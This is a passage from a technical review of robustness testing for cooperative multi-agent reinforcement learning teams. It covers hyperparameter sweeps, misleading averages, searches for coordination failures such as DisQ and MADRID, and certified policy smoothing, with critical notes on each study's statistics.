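The three algorithms did not differ significantly in overall robustness, but MADDPG did better when actions were disturbed, and MAPPO and HAPPO did better when observations were. Li and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the first result. MADDPG explores by adding noise to its actions throughout training, so its teams train with slightly perturbed actions, while the policies of the other two become nearly deterministic. Li and colleagues attribute the second result to the centralised critic in MAPPO and HAPPO, which is less convincing because MADDPG also has one.

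In 9 of the 18 tasks, the choice of hyperparameters affected performance more than the choice of algorithm (p < .001). In the most sensitive task, a single change altered robustness by 1,123 per cent. That count of 9 depends on the range of hyperparameters and algorithms tested. The learning rates spanned a factor of 100, whereas two of the three algorithms are closely related, so a comparison with more varied algorithms and only sensible learning rates might give a different result.

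Three choices helped on average:

- keeping the best version of a team seen during training instead of the last one (early stopping)
- letting the critic learn faster than the policies
- using Leaky ReLU, a network component that still passes a weak signal where the standard version passes none.

Three common practices lowered the scores: parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same network; GAE, which estimates how much better an action was than expected; and PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets during training. The effect of each setting depends on the task and on what else the developer changes. Parameter sharing helped in traffic, where the agents are alike. When Li and colleagues analysed combinations of settings, both Leaky ReLU and switching off GAE received negative weights, although each had helped when it was the only change.

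With the best combination for each task, robustness improved by 34.78 per cent on average and undisturbed performance by 52.60 per cent. So tuning for robustness did not require a sacrifice in normal conditions. The percentages need some care, though. For single changes, Li and colleagues divide the gain by the default team's lead over an untrained team:

$$\frac{R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

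If the combined figure uses the same scale, 34.78 per cent means that the lead over an untrained team grew by about a third, not that the return did. When a severe perturbation leaves the default team barely better than an untrained one, the denominator is very small, so a modest gain becomes a very large percentage. This may explain a figure like 1,123 per cent.

The test also favoured the tuned teams. Li and colleagues chose the best settings by the same scores whose improvement they report, and early stopping keeps the version with the highest sum of those scores. When many candidates are compared this way, the best score is partly due to luck in measurement. They also applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, a method that trains teams for robustness, and its robustness rose by 65.83 per cent. This is better evidence because they had not chosen the settings on ERNIE teams, but the simulators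 were the same. A stricter test would hold back some types of perturbation until the tuning was finished.

### What an average can hide

As in the warehouse example, an average score depends on how much weight each perturbation gets. By changing the weights, a tester can move the average anywhere between the team's worst and best scores. Using equal weights is also a choice. Imagine a team that keeps all of its return under action and environment perturbations but loses all of it whenever its observations are disturbed. Six of the 13 settings in the sweep disturb observations, so the team would average 54 per cent if all settings counted equally and 67 per cent if the three channels did. With settings weighted equally, a team that failed completely in one setting and kept all of its return in the other 12 would average 92 per cent.

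Weighting the 13 settings equally would also favour attacks, because eight of them use greedy or learned methods. Only one is an environment shift, which is probably the most common problem for a machine used outside its simulator. The sweep therefore addresses only part of the 2023 survey's complaint about attacks. It covers more channels, but it still tests observations and actions largely with attacks, which can have search gaps.

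*AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) gives a measured example of a misleading average. It studies faults in messages, which the 13 settings leave out. Four agents on a grid exchanged information while the testers delayed or dropped messages, cut the bandwidth, put the agents' clocks out of step, let their information go out of date, or corrupted what they reported. The agents followed hand-written rules instead of learned policies, so the results show how faults can interact with a team's design but don't measure how often trained teams fail.

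In one task, the agents pooled their reports of where objects were. At the highest severity, the six faults lowered the accuracy score by 28.5 per cent on average, but four of them had no effect. The other two, outdated and corrupted information, each lowered the score from 95.8 to 14.0, a loss of about 85 per cent. The team accepted an object if any agent reported it, so missing messages did no harm, but false ones added objects that weren't there. If the testers had included two more harmless kinds of delay, the average loss would have dropped to about 21 per cent with no change in the team.

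Rare failures nearly disappear from an average even when the weights are realistic. If some condition stops all work in one shift out of 1,000, the average falls by only 0.1 per cent. That may be acceptable if the only result is delayed parcels, but not if the condition makes quadrotors crash into people. The sweep may also never sample the condition. If 1 per cent of environments cause a collapse, 50 random draws will miss all of them about 60 per cent of the time, so using the worst result from 50 draws gives only limited protection.

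Statistical cleaning can also hide failures. Before averaging the effects of hyperparameters, Li and colleagues moved the most extreme values closer to the rest, a standard way to keep a few outliers from dominating a result. This makes sense for finding settings that usually help, but in a robustness test the outliers may be the failures that the developer needs to see. A tester should publish the score for every perturbation alongside the average, so that readers can weight the scores for their own use.

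Testing a disturbance at only one size also can't show how performance changes with severity. Bansal and Gangwani measured each fault at 11 levels of severity. In a navigation task, where agents depend on messages to learn their destinations, performance declined gradually as bandwidth shrank. With outdated information, performance dropped suddenly once the information was eight steps old. Li and colleagues fixed one size for each group of victims, so their tests could fall on either side of such a drop.

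### Teams, algorithms and people that sweeps leave out

The study covers only policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, and lists this as a limitation. QMIX, the subject of many attack tests, belongs to a different family that learns the values of actions. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) tests that family, but under a much narrower disturbance. On one StarCraft map, random noise shifted the enemy positions that each agent saw. Teams trained to expect small deviations won more often under this noise than ordinary teams, while those trained to expect large ones became too cautious and did worse. The result doesn't show whether the weak correlations between channels also hold for this family.

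The sweep by Li and colleagues includes no human participants, and none of its 13 settings models a person. An agent that acts at random 20 per cent of the time behaves little like a colleague who works normally for an hour and then leaves to answer the phone.

Other suites cover many perturbations but test them on few teams. *Robust Gymnasium* has twelve multi-agent tasks, but in the main team experiment Gu and colleagues tested only two algorithms, MAPPO and a version without a shared critic, on one simulated running robot controlled by two agents. They also applied the disturbances during training. This tests how well agents learn in noisy conditions, but a developer may want to know how a trained team performs when it first encounters noise. In their single-agent experiments, performance fell faster when the disturbance was absent from training.

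*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer suite in which up to five robot hands play the piano. It has separate tracks for robustness, with 216 task settings, and for teams, with 144. In the robustness track, a single policy controls all the hands, and disturbed actions and shifted starting positions reduced performance the most. In the team track, several agents share the hands without any disturbances, and learning was hardest when more than one agent could reach the same keys. Xu and colleagues keep the tracks separate so that they can trace a difference in performance to one cause. As a result, the suite doesn't show whether agents that share keys are affected more when one hand starts in the wrong place.

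### Several disturbances at once

The 2023 survey also criticized researchers for seldom disturbing more than one thing at a time, and the sweep by Li and colleagues applies its 13 perturbations separately. Work on single robots suggests that separate tests can mislead. Chen and colleagues took the strongest method that learns by interacting with its environment and the strongest that learns from recorded data, and exposed both to several disturbances at once. The combination reduced performance more than any single disturbance did, and left both methods with less than half of their undisturbed score.

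*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) compares separate and combined perturbations more exactly, using six robot policies that turn camera images and plain-language instructions into movements. From each starting position, the robot faces six perturbations one at a time, then all six together at the same values. Some runs fail only when the perturbations are combined, while others succeed because the perturbations partly offset one another. These changes in outcome reached 34.5 per cent in the most affected condition. A robot's record under separate perturbations is therefore an unreliable guide to how it handles them together. In a team, perturbations can combine in more places, for example when one agent receives a message late while another has a weak motor.

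Testing every combination of faults soon requires a lot of computation. Bansal and Gangwani tested lost messages combined with reduced bandwidth and left the other combinations to future work, because six faults at 11 levels each allow almost 1.8 million combinations. At the speed they report for their very simple simulator, running 30 episodes of each would take about four days for one task and one way of communicating. Simulated robot hands and quadrotors need far more computation per episode, so testers using them have to choose which combinations to try.

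## Searches for failures in undisturbed teams

A team can fail while every sensor, motor and message works normally. In attack tests and sweeps, these failures are part of the baseline. To find them, a tester leaves the agents alone and varies their starting situation.

Suppose two warehouse robots often meet at the mouth of a narrow aisle. In nearly all their training episodes, only one of them was carrying a shelf, and they learned to let the loaded robot go first. Nobody programmed this rule, and each robot's network contains only that robot's half of it. Then a shift starts with both robots loaded at the aisle. Each drives in, which would have been right if the other had waited as it did in training, and they block each other.

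*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices among the agents rather than by one agent's inability to act well alone. Each agent still picks the action it estimates to be best, but its estimates include assumptions about teammates that hold only in familiar situations. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem as overfitting. Agents that train together, especially if they share one network, can fit their coordination so closely to the training conditions that it fails under other conditions.

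### Test cases, thresholds and search

In search-based testing, a test case is a starting state $s_0$, such as the positions of the robots and shelves. The tester runs the trained team from that state for one episode and adds up the reward. The test case fails if the total is below a threshold $\theta$:

$$R(s_0) = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_L < \theta .$$

The tester can set $\theta$ a fixed number of standard deviations below the team's mean return, or at a low percentile of its returns in ordinary episodes.

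Random search draws starting states at random and runs an episode from each. Genetic search uses the results of earlier episodes to choose new starts. In Gross and colleagues' version, the tester runs an episode from each of 200 random starts and keeps the two with the lowest returns as parents. Each coordinate of a new start comes from one of the two parents and then has a 10 per cent chance of a small random change. The new starts replace the old ones, and the cycle repeats. A budget of 1,000 episodes allows about five cycles.

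Researchers developed these methods for single agents. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), for example, reports that a guided search found more faults than random testing, whether the search began with 500, 1,050 or 3,000 episodes. The methods work unchanged on a team, but they don't use the fact that several agents each estimate the same future reward.

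### Choosing tests by disagreement

Gross and colleagues built their method, DisQ (short for "disagreeing Q-values"), on those estimates. An agent trained by Q-learning has a function $Q_i(o_i, a)$, which estimates the return that will follow if agent $i$ sees $o_i$ and takes action $a$. Its highest value over all actions is the return that the agent expects if it acts as well as it can:

$$Q_i^{\max}(s) = \max_a Q_i(o_i, a).$$

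The tester computes this number for every agent at a candidate starting state and adds up the differences between all pairs:

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| Q_i^{\max}(s) - Q_j^{\max}(s) \right| .$$

In an example from Gross and colleagues, one agent's estimated return for its best action is 100 and the other's is only 20, so $D = 80$. Both agents trained on the same reward, so their estimates should be close, and Gross and colleagues treat the gap as a contradiction. If a third agent's estimate were 60, $D$ would be the sum of the gaps between each pair, 80 + 40 + 40 = 160. Larger teams have more pairs and so larger sums, which means each team needs its own threshold.

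The tester sets that threshold, $\lambda$, by running the first 25 episodes of the budget from random starts and taking the 90th percentile of their $D$ values. After that, the tester discards any candidate with $D(s) \le \lambda$ without running it. The check needs one pass through each agent's network and no simulation. In genetic search, a discarded candidate receives the worst possible score, so it never becomes a parent.

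Twenty-five episodes is a small sample for locating the top tenth. When Gross and colleagues repeated the calibration many times on resampled data, the share of starts that passed the check averaged 12.8 per cent but ranged from 4.4 to 24.6 per cent in the middle 90 per cent of repetitions. A stricter cut-off at the top 1 per cent was too unreliable to use with so few episodes.

### Results in four games

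The experiments used four simulated games. In Simple Spread, two to six agents must cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent knows which landmark is the target but cannot move, and a second agent can move but must learn the target from the first agent's messages. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins on a grid. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight.

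Gross and colleagues trained two teams for each setting, 16 in total. One used a single network for all agents, which they call centralised, and the other used a separate network for each agent, which they call decentralised. They tested every team with random and genetic search, each with and without DisQ. Each test had a budget of 1,000 episodes and was repeated 25 times, so each method had a total budget of 25,000 episodes per team. Starts that DisQ discarded counted towards this budget, so the versions with DisQ ran only 2,727 to 9,789 episodes.

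For these comparisons, an episode counted as a failure if its return was at or below the 5th percentile of returns under random testing. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5 per cent. For some of the teams, the table gives the share of executed episodes that failed.

| Team | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, centralised | 5.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
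| Speaker Listener, decentralised | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, decentralised | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, centralised | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Coin Collector, centralised | 8.6% | 13.2% | 15.3% | 25.0% |
| Coin Collector, decentralised | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, centralised | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

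Genetic search with DisQ had its best results in Speaker Listener. With the centralised team, it raised the failure rate from 0.050 to 0.182. With the decentralised team, it found 1,008 failures in 4,444 executed episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000 and genetic search alone found 2,691 in 25,000. That is about 4 executed episodes per failure with DisQ, 9 with plain genetic search and 20 with random testing. DisQ is the better choice if running episodes takes a lot of time or compute. If it doesn't, plain genetic search is better for a tester who wants as many failures as possible from 25,000 starts.

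Gross and colleagues conclude that DisQ improves both random and genetic search in most settings. Their failure rates support this only for random search, where DisQ raised the rate for 12 of the 16 teams, compared with 8 for genetic search. In the centralised version of Simple Spread with three agents, the failure rate of genetic search fell from 20.7 to 5.9 per cent because DisQ discarded many of the starts that genetic search was good at finding.

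With the centralised Coin Collector team, genetic search with DisQ chose episodes with a higher average return than random testing (27.55 against 21.41), yet a quarter of them were failures, against a baseline of 8.6 per cent. (The baseline is above 5 per cent because many episodes tied at the threshold.) The selected episodes were more extreme in both directions, so a tester who looked only at the average would have thought that the search had failed. Plain genetic search showed the same pattern, so Gross and colleagues suspect that the search, more than the filter, is the cause. Their genetic search fixes only the agents' starting positions, and the game randomises everything else on each run. In Coin Collector those positions account for 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in return, so a start that did badly once may do well the next time. With the decentralised Coin Collector team, only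 plain genetic search differed significantly from random testing.

In Knight Wizard Zombies, the starting positions account for 0.4 per cent of the variation, and no method changed the average return by more than 0.3 per cent. A search over starting positions can find almost nothing in such a game, with or without a filter.

DisQ also depends on how well the agents have learned to predict their return. When Gross and colleagues tested a centralised Simple Spread team after 10 million of its 100 million training steps, DisQ steered random search away from failures, giving it a failure rate of 2.7 per cent, about half that of random testing. Plain genetic search had a failure rate of 30.2 per cent at the same stage, so it is a better choice for testing partly trained teams.

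### Low return and poor coordination

A team's return can fall below the threshold because the agents failed to coordinate, because one of them played badly, or because the start would have been hard for any team. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate coordination failures from individual ones. They checked how often low return coincided with events that an observer could see, using 25,000 random episodes for each team.

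| Event and team | In failed episodes | In other episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in Simple Spread (2 agents), centralised | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| Collision in Simple Spread (2 agents), decentralised | 47.6% | 21.7% |
| Listener ends nearest a wrong landmark, centralised | 98.6% | 64.5% |
| Listener ends nearest a wrong landmark, decentralised | 99.2% | 64.4% |

Visible clashes were 1.4 to 2.2 times as common in failed episodes, so they are related to low return. But more than half of the failures in Simple Spread involved no collision. Some of these may still be coordination failures that a collision count misses, since two agents can head for the same landmark without touching and leave another uncovered.

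The standard Speaker Listener game has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored the speaker would finish nearest a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Across all episodes, these listeners did so about 66 per cent of the time, so the teams seem to have learned little or nothing about communicating. DisQ did best in this game, where coordination was already failing from most starts. The return threshold therefore mainly picks out the episodes in which the listener finished far from the target.

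The gap between the two agents' estimates of return is hard to interpret in this game. In the standard version, the speaker observes only which landmark is the target, so its initial estimate can take only three values. The listener sees where the landmarks are, so its initial estimate changes with every start. A large gap may therefore mean only that the listener expects an unusually low or high return from its starting position. Agents with different information can expect different returns without either being wrong.

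Agents can also make the same prediction while their plans conflict. Both robots at the aisle may expect a full delivery count because each assumes the other will wait. There is then no gap, so DisQ would discard the start. Failures without a gap may be common. In 5,000 random episodes with the centralised two-agent Simple Spread team, 73.8 per cent of the failures had no gap above the threshold at any step. With the decentralised team the share was only 18.2 per cent, but most of the gaps appeared after the start, where DisQ does not check for them.

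Gross and colleagues examined two selected episodes from Simple Spread in detail. In one, both agents predicted a return of about −40, but the team scored −83.07. The agents' estimates differed by 4.5, about a tenth of the shortfall. In the other, the estimates differed by 9.57 and the team scored −107, but both agents had predicted about −95, far below the average of about −35 for such a team. A simpler rule, running the starts with the lowest predicted returns, might also have found this second failure. Without a comparison against that rule, it is unclear how much of DisQ's success comes from disagreement and how much from starts for which every agent predicts a low return.

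A tester could check whether a failure was one of coordination by returning to the same start and giving each agent a new partner trained to work with it. If both agents then do well, their original choices were incompatible, but if one does badly with every partner, that agent is at fault. A coordination failure may have no single culprit, since either robot at the aisle could have waited. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run often has several reasonable explanations that blame different agents, because there was more than one right way to do the job. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with AI agents working across organisations, uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. A simulator can record every step, but the record doesn't help assign blame if no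 single step was decisive.

Testers can record more than the return. Cardei and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that published results on cooperative teams mostly report return, reward and win rate, often with only one type of measure per environment. Counts of duplicated work, idle agents and delays would help testers choose which low-scoring episodes to examine for clashes between agents, though they would not establish which agent was at fault.

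### Ranking situations by regret

In Simple Spread, every team will score badly if the landmarks are far from the agents, so a search for low returns will find mostly such starts. To avoid this, Samvelyan and colleagues ranked starts by regret instead. They tested their method, MADRID, on simulated football.

Their target was TiZero, a team of ten learned players and a goalkeeper run by the game. TiZero had trained for 45 days, largely by playing against itself, and beat earlier learned teams by a wide margin. A test case consists of the positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. Since nobody knows the best possible policy, Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 reference policies in its place: 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and the game's three built-in bots. For a situation $s$, they estimated regret as

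$$V_s(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V_s(\pi_T, \pi_T),$$

where $V_s(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ is 1 if team $A$ scores, −1 if team $B$ scores and 0 if neither does. A reference policy $\pi_R$ and TiZero, $\pi_T$, each take the same side from the same positions against TiZero. The estimate is positive if the reference does better, and it is a lower bound on the true regret.

MADRID stores the situations it finds in an archive that divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. Each cell has one place for each reference policy, 8,160 in total. The search picks a stored situation, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, and plays the new situation four times. It keeps the new situation if its place in the archive is empty or holds one with lower regret. Since a new situation can replace only the one in its own place, the archive can't fill up with variants of one weakness in front of goal.

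TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies on randomly generated situations, but in about 90 per cent of the situations in the final archive, a nominally weaker policy outperformed it. In these archived situations, the reference policies scored about 70 per cent of the time within 128 steps, while a game normally lasts 3,000. The regret estimates are probably somewhat too high, because the archive keeps the highest of many averages, each taken over only four games. A tester can correct for this by replaying the stored situations.

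Samvelyan and colleagues watched the worst situations and described 11 kinds of mistake. TiZero's players passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot into their own goal without pressure, and ran back and forth in one spot. Attackers shot from narrow angles or while sprinting, hesitated until the goalkeeper had the ball, and failed to chase balls they could have reached. Defenders took poor lines, and three of them let a slow-running opponent get past. Players also kept the ball when a teammate was better placed. Sometimes the whole team ran back towards its own goal and left a lone attacker with the ball at the other end.

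Most of these are errors by one player. The team that runs the wrong way comes closest to a coordination failure, and the passing errors involve at least two players. MADRID doesn't separate individual errors from coordination failures, but a developer can, because each entry includes a replay of a policy that handled the same position better. The replay also makes the evidence stronger than a low return alone, because it proves that the loss was avoidable.

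The approach misses a mistake by TiZero if all 51 reference policies make it too, because the estimated regret is then zero. Forty-eight of these policies come from TiZero's own training, so shared mistakes are likely. The search is also slow, taking about 8.5 days for 5,000 iterations.

### Many failures or many kinds of failure

Many failed episodes may result from the same mistake. MADRID spreads its search over the pitch, but DisQ has no such mechanism. *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes finding varied failures the main goal. Its framework, MASTest, favours test cases in which individual agents or the whole team behave in new ways. It also alters agents' actions at critical moments, so it is partly an attack test, and some of the failures it finds might never occur in an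 undisturbed team.

Ma and colleagues tested MASTest on a navigation task and on StarCraft II. On the navigation task, the failures it found were on average 30 to 104 per cent further apart than those found by earlier methods, and it found 71 to 300 per cent more distinct failure patterns. On StarCraft II, the average distance between failures was 74 to 370 per cent greater, and the number of distinct patterns was 50 to 500 per cent higher. Unlike DisQ, MASTest can't judge whether an episode is worth running until it has run it.

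Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, later ran MASTest as a baseline in a search for a different kind of failure. Their agents receive individual rewards, and an episode fails if the rewards are too unequal. They measured this by Jain's index, which for $N$ agents with total rewards $x_i$ is

$$\frac{(x_1 + \dots + x_N)^2}{N\,(x_1^2 + \dots + x_N^2)} .$$

The fairness index equals 1 when all rewards are equal and $1/N$ when one agent receives everything. Judged by this index, MASTest found fewer failures than random testing for all six combinations of task and algorithm. In one navigation test, it averaged 1.0 failure per run, against 84.3 for random testing and 1,126.5 for FairTest. In the foraging tasks, the standard deviation of its results across runs was about as large as the mean.

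Ma and colleagues built MASTest to find failures of the team's task, not unequal rewards, so this result doesn't show that it is a poor method. It means that a ranking of search methods holds only for the kind of failure used to produce it. Even for one kind of failure, methods can rank differently by the number of failures they find and by the variety of those failures. On one navigation team, FairTest found 1,055 failures and another method found 736, but the other method's failures covered 53 per cent of the possible states and FairTest's covered 44 per cent.

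The failure count also depends on which episodes the tester includes in the budget. Wang and Xie gave every method 18,000 episodes, yet FairTest averaged 20,592 failures on one foraging team, more than one per budgeted episode. The budget appears to leave out the 7,500 candidate episodes that begin each of FairTest's three rounds. Including them would bring the total to about 40,500 episodes, in which random testing would have found roughly 10,600 failures at its measured rate. FairTest would then have found about twice as many failures as random testing, instead of about four times as many.

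### What the failures depend on

These searches have found mistakes that no attacker caused, such as TiZero's own goals, which would matter to anyone who wanted to use the team. However, the number of failures a search reports depends largely on the threshold for failure. Gross and colleagues, for example, define failure as the worst 5 per cent of a team's own episodes, so an excellent team and a useless one both fail about 5 per cent of the time. This definition is convenient for comparing search methods, but the resulting failure rate does not measure how robust a team is.

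Teams fell more than two standard deviations below their own means in 0 to 5.6 per cent of random episodes, depending on the team. This measure compares each team only with its own usual performance. If a warehouse needs 12 parcels per shift, a team that always delivers 5 would never count as failing, while a team that usually delivers 20 might count as failing when it delivers 15. For a decision about deployment, the threshold should come from the job's requirements, in this case 12 parcels.

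The range of starting situations is also a choice. MADRID begins by placing the players almost anywhere on the pitch, including in some arrangements that may never occur in a match. If the robots always start from their charging stations, a failure that begins in the middle of an aisle matters only if the robots can get into that position during a shift. But a search limited to normal starts will miss failures that develop later. Recording the states that teams reach in long runs and restarting from them would address both concerns.

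DisQ also requires access to each agent's value estimates, which an outside tester may not have. Many teams don't have suitable estimates. A MAPPO team normally shares one critic, so the disagreement between its agents' estimates is always zero. MADDPG gives each agent a critic, but that critic rates the joint action, and Gross and colleagues say this would require a different definition of the gap between estimates. QMIX may also be unsuitable, because its agents' individual estimates only have to combine into a good estimate for the team and can differ widely without any conflict. MADRID doesn't need access to the target team's internals, but its best reference policies were versions saved during training, which usually only the developer has.

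A guided search gives a distorted failure rate. DisQ deliberately chooses bad starts, so if 22.7 per cent of its chosen episodes fail, that doesn't mean 22.7 per cent of shifts will fail. To estimate the failure rate in use and put a confidence bound on it, a tester has to draw starts at random from the conditions the team will actually meet.

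## Certificates and statistical guarantees

Suppose a warehouse team fails a shift when it delivers fewer than 12 parcels. A tester runs 3,000 simulated shifts, each from a starting position drawn at random from those the team will meet in use, and sees no failures. If the team's true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is below 5 per cent for any $p$ above about 0.1 per cent. The tester can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the team fails in fewer than about one shift in 1,000.

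Others can check this claim because it specifies a property (at least 12 parcels per shift), a set of conditions (those starting positions, with no disturbance) and a bound that they can recompute, from new shifts if they distrust the old ones. A robustness measure is verifiable only if it has all three. For disturbed teams, the conditions are the perturbation set $\mathcal{U}$.

A certificate is a guarantee, absolute or at a stated confidence, that a property holds throughout a stated set of conditions. For worst-case return it gives a lower bound $L$, while the most damaging attack found, $\hat{u}$, gives an upper bound:

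$$L \le J_{\min}(\pi) \le J(\pi, \hat{u}).$$

If a certificate guarantees 14 parcels and the strongest attack found leaves 18, the true worst case lies between those numbers, so the team meets a requirement of 12. A certificate of only 9 would not prove that the team fails, because the guaranteed number may be lower than the true worst case.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates guarantees about a single decision from guarantees about a whole run, and points out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors add up. Most practical tools provide guarantees about single decisions because these are much easier to compute.

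### What a clean record proves

After $n$ independent episodes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

One failure in 3,000 episodes, instead of none, would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.10 to about 0.16 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million episodes without a failure, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not with real robots.

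The bound covers only the sampled conditions. If no motor failed during the 3,000 shifts, the record provides no evidence about how the team performs when one does. The bound is also on an average over those conditions, so, as in a sweep, the sample can miss a rare arrangement of shelves that always stops the team. An attacker who can create that arrangement will make the team fail every day.

The tester also has to freeze the team's policies and set the number of episodes before testing begins. A developer who retrains the team after each failure and reruns the same 3,000 starts until none fails has fitted the team to the test. Bounding what happens under deliberately chosen disturbances requires a method that covers every disturbance in the perturbation set, including those never sampled.

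### Smoothing each agent's choice

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first such method for cooperative teams. It applies to teams that learn action values, such as those trained with QMIX. Its perturbation set contains every change to an agent's observation up to a given size, measured by the Euclidean (L2) norm.

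Mu and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the observation, record which action the agent's policy chooses, and repeat this 10,000 times. The smoothed agent takes the action that came up most often. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of that action under noise, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. No change to the observation smaller than

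$$d = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

can alter the smoothed agent's choice. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the safe radius is $0.05 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.128$.

The formula works because an attacker who shifts the observation also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. A shift of size $\varepsilon$ can lower $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$ and raise $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most the same amount. At $\varepsilon = 0.128$, both probabilities could reach one half, and beyond that the runner-up could become more probable. The argument holds for any network, so it doesn't require analysing the weights.

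The radius limits the change to the observation as a whole. Within a radius of 0.128, an attacker who alters all 100 numbers in an observation equally could change each by at most 0.0128. Whether this is a large change depends on the units, which a tester should report with the radius.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed team, which may play worse than the original. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports that earlier smoothed policies for single agents earned notably less reward than unsmoothed ones in normal conditions and did little or no better under attack. It proposes training methods that avoid much of this loss. A tester who certifies a smoothed team should therefore also report its return in normal conditions.

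### How errors accumulate

The 10,000 samples only estimate the probabilities, so each certified radius has some chance $\alpha$ of being wrong. Certifying a team decision requires every agent's action to stay unchanged, so Mu and colleagues start from the smallest radius among the $N$ agents. They note that the chance of at least one error can be as high as $N\alpha$. With four agents tested at 5 per cent each, that chance can reach 20 per cent per step (18.5 per cent if the errors are independent), and a 50-step episode involves 200 such tests.

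The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests, $H$. Mu and colleagues consider this too conservative and use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/H$, and accepts the first $k$. For example, if four agents have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the Bonferroni correction accepts only values up to $0.05/4 = 0.0125$ and certifies two agents. Benjamini-Hochberg certifies three, because 0.03 is below $3 \times 0.05/4 = 0.0375$.

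The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of wrong certifications among those accepted. The chance that at least one of them is wrong can be higher than that limit, and one wrong action may be enough to cause a collision.

Mu and colleagues also multiply each p-value by the agent's importance, which is the estimated team value of its current action minus the average value over the actions it might take instead. This is meant to make the test less strict for agents whose actions hardly affect the team. But importance is measured in units of reward, so doubling every reward would double it and could change which agents pass, even if every agent behaved the same. It also depends on value estimates for actions the team rarely takes, and Mu and colleagues themselves call these estimates unreliable.

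The radius for a state is the smallest among the agents that pass the test, and agents that fail are excluded from the calculation. The excluded agents may be the ones whose actions are easiest to change, so readers need to know which agents the certificate covers.

### A lower bound on team reward

A guarantee about single actions doesn't show how much reward the team will keep. Mu and colleagues therefore search a tree of possible episodes. At each step, an agent that passes its test keeps its most common action. For an agent that fails, the search tries both its most common and second most common actions, and each combination of the agents' actions starts a new branch. The certified reward is the lowest total reward among the finished branches, and it holds for changes up to the smallest radius found during the search.

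The tree can grow very quickly. If two agents fail their tests at each of ten steps, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, branches. When rewards can't be negative, the search can abandon any branch whose total reward already exceeds the lowest total found. The search follows one outcome for each joint action, so the result applies to a deterministic game from one starting state.

Mu and colleagues tested the method on Checkers, a game with two agents, and Switch, a game with four. They used QMIX and VDN, a simpler method that sums the agents' value estimates. The last column shows the reward under an attack on the observations.

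| Team | Noise $\sigma$ | Certified radius | Guaranteed reward | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers, 2 agents | 0.1 | 0.0309 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| QMIX, Checkers, 2 agents | 0.1 | 0.0384 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| VDN, Switch, 4 agents | 0.03 | 0.0147 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| VDN, Switch, 4 agents | 0.06 | 0.0284 | 14.4 | 19.4 |
| VDN, Switch, 4 agents | 0.1 | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |
| QMIX, Switch, 4 agents | 0.1 | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

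(The published table gives 0.284 for the fourth row, which is probably a misprint, since the radii at the noise levels on either side are 0.0147 and 0.036.)

In Switch, the certificate gives a lower bound on the VDN team's worst case, and the attack gives an upper bound. At the lowest noise level, both bounds are 19.4. The worst case is between 14.4 and 19.4 at the middle level, and between 14 and 14.4 at the highest.

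A team can have a large certified radius and still perform poorly. In Checkers, the QMIX team had a larger radius than the VDN team but earned a quarter of the reward. In Switch, the QMIX team has a guaranteed reward of −20, so its behaviour is stable but poor.

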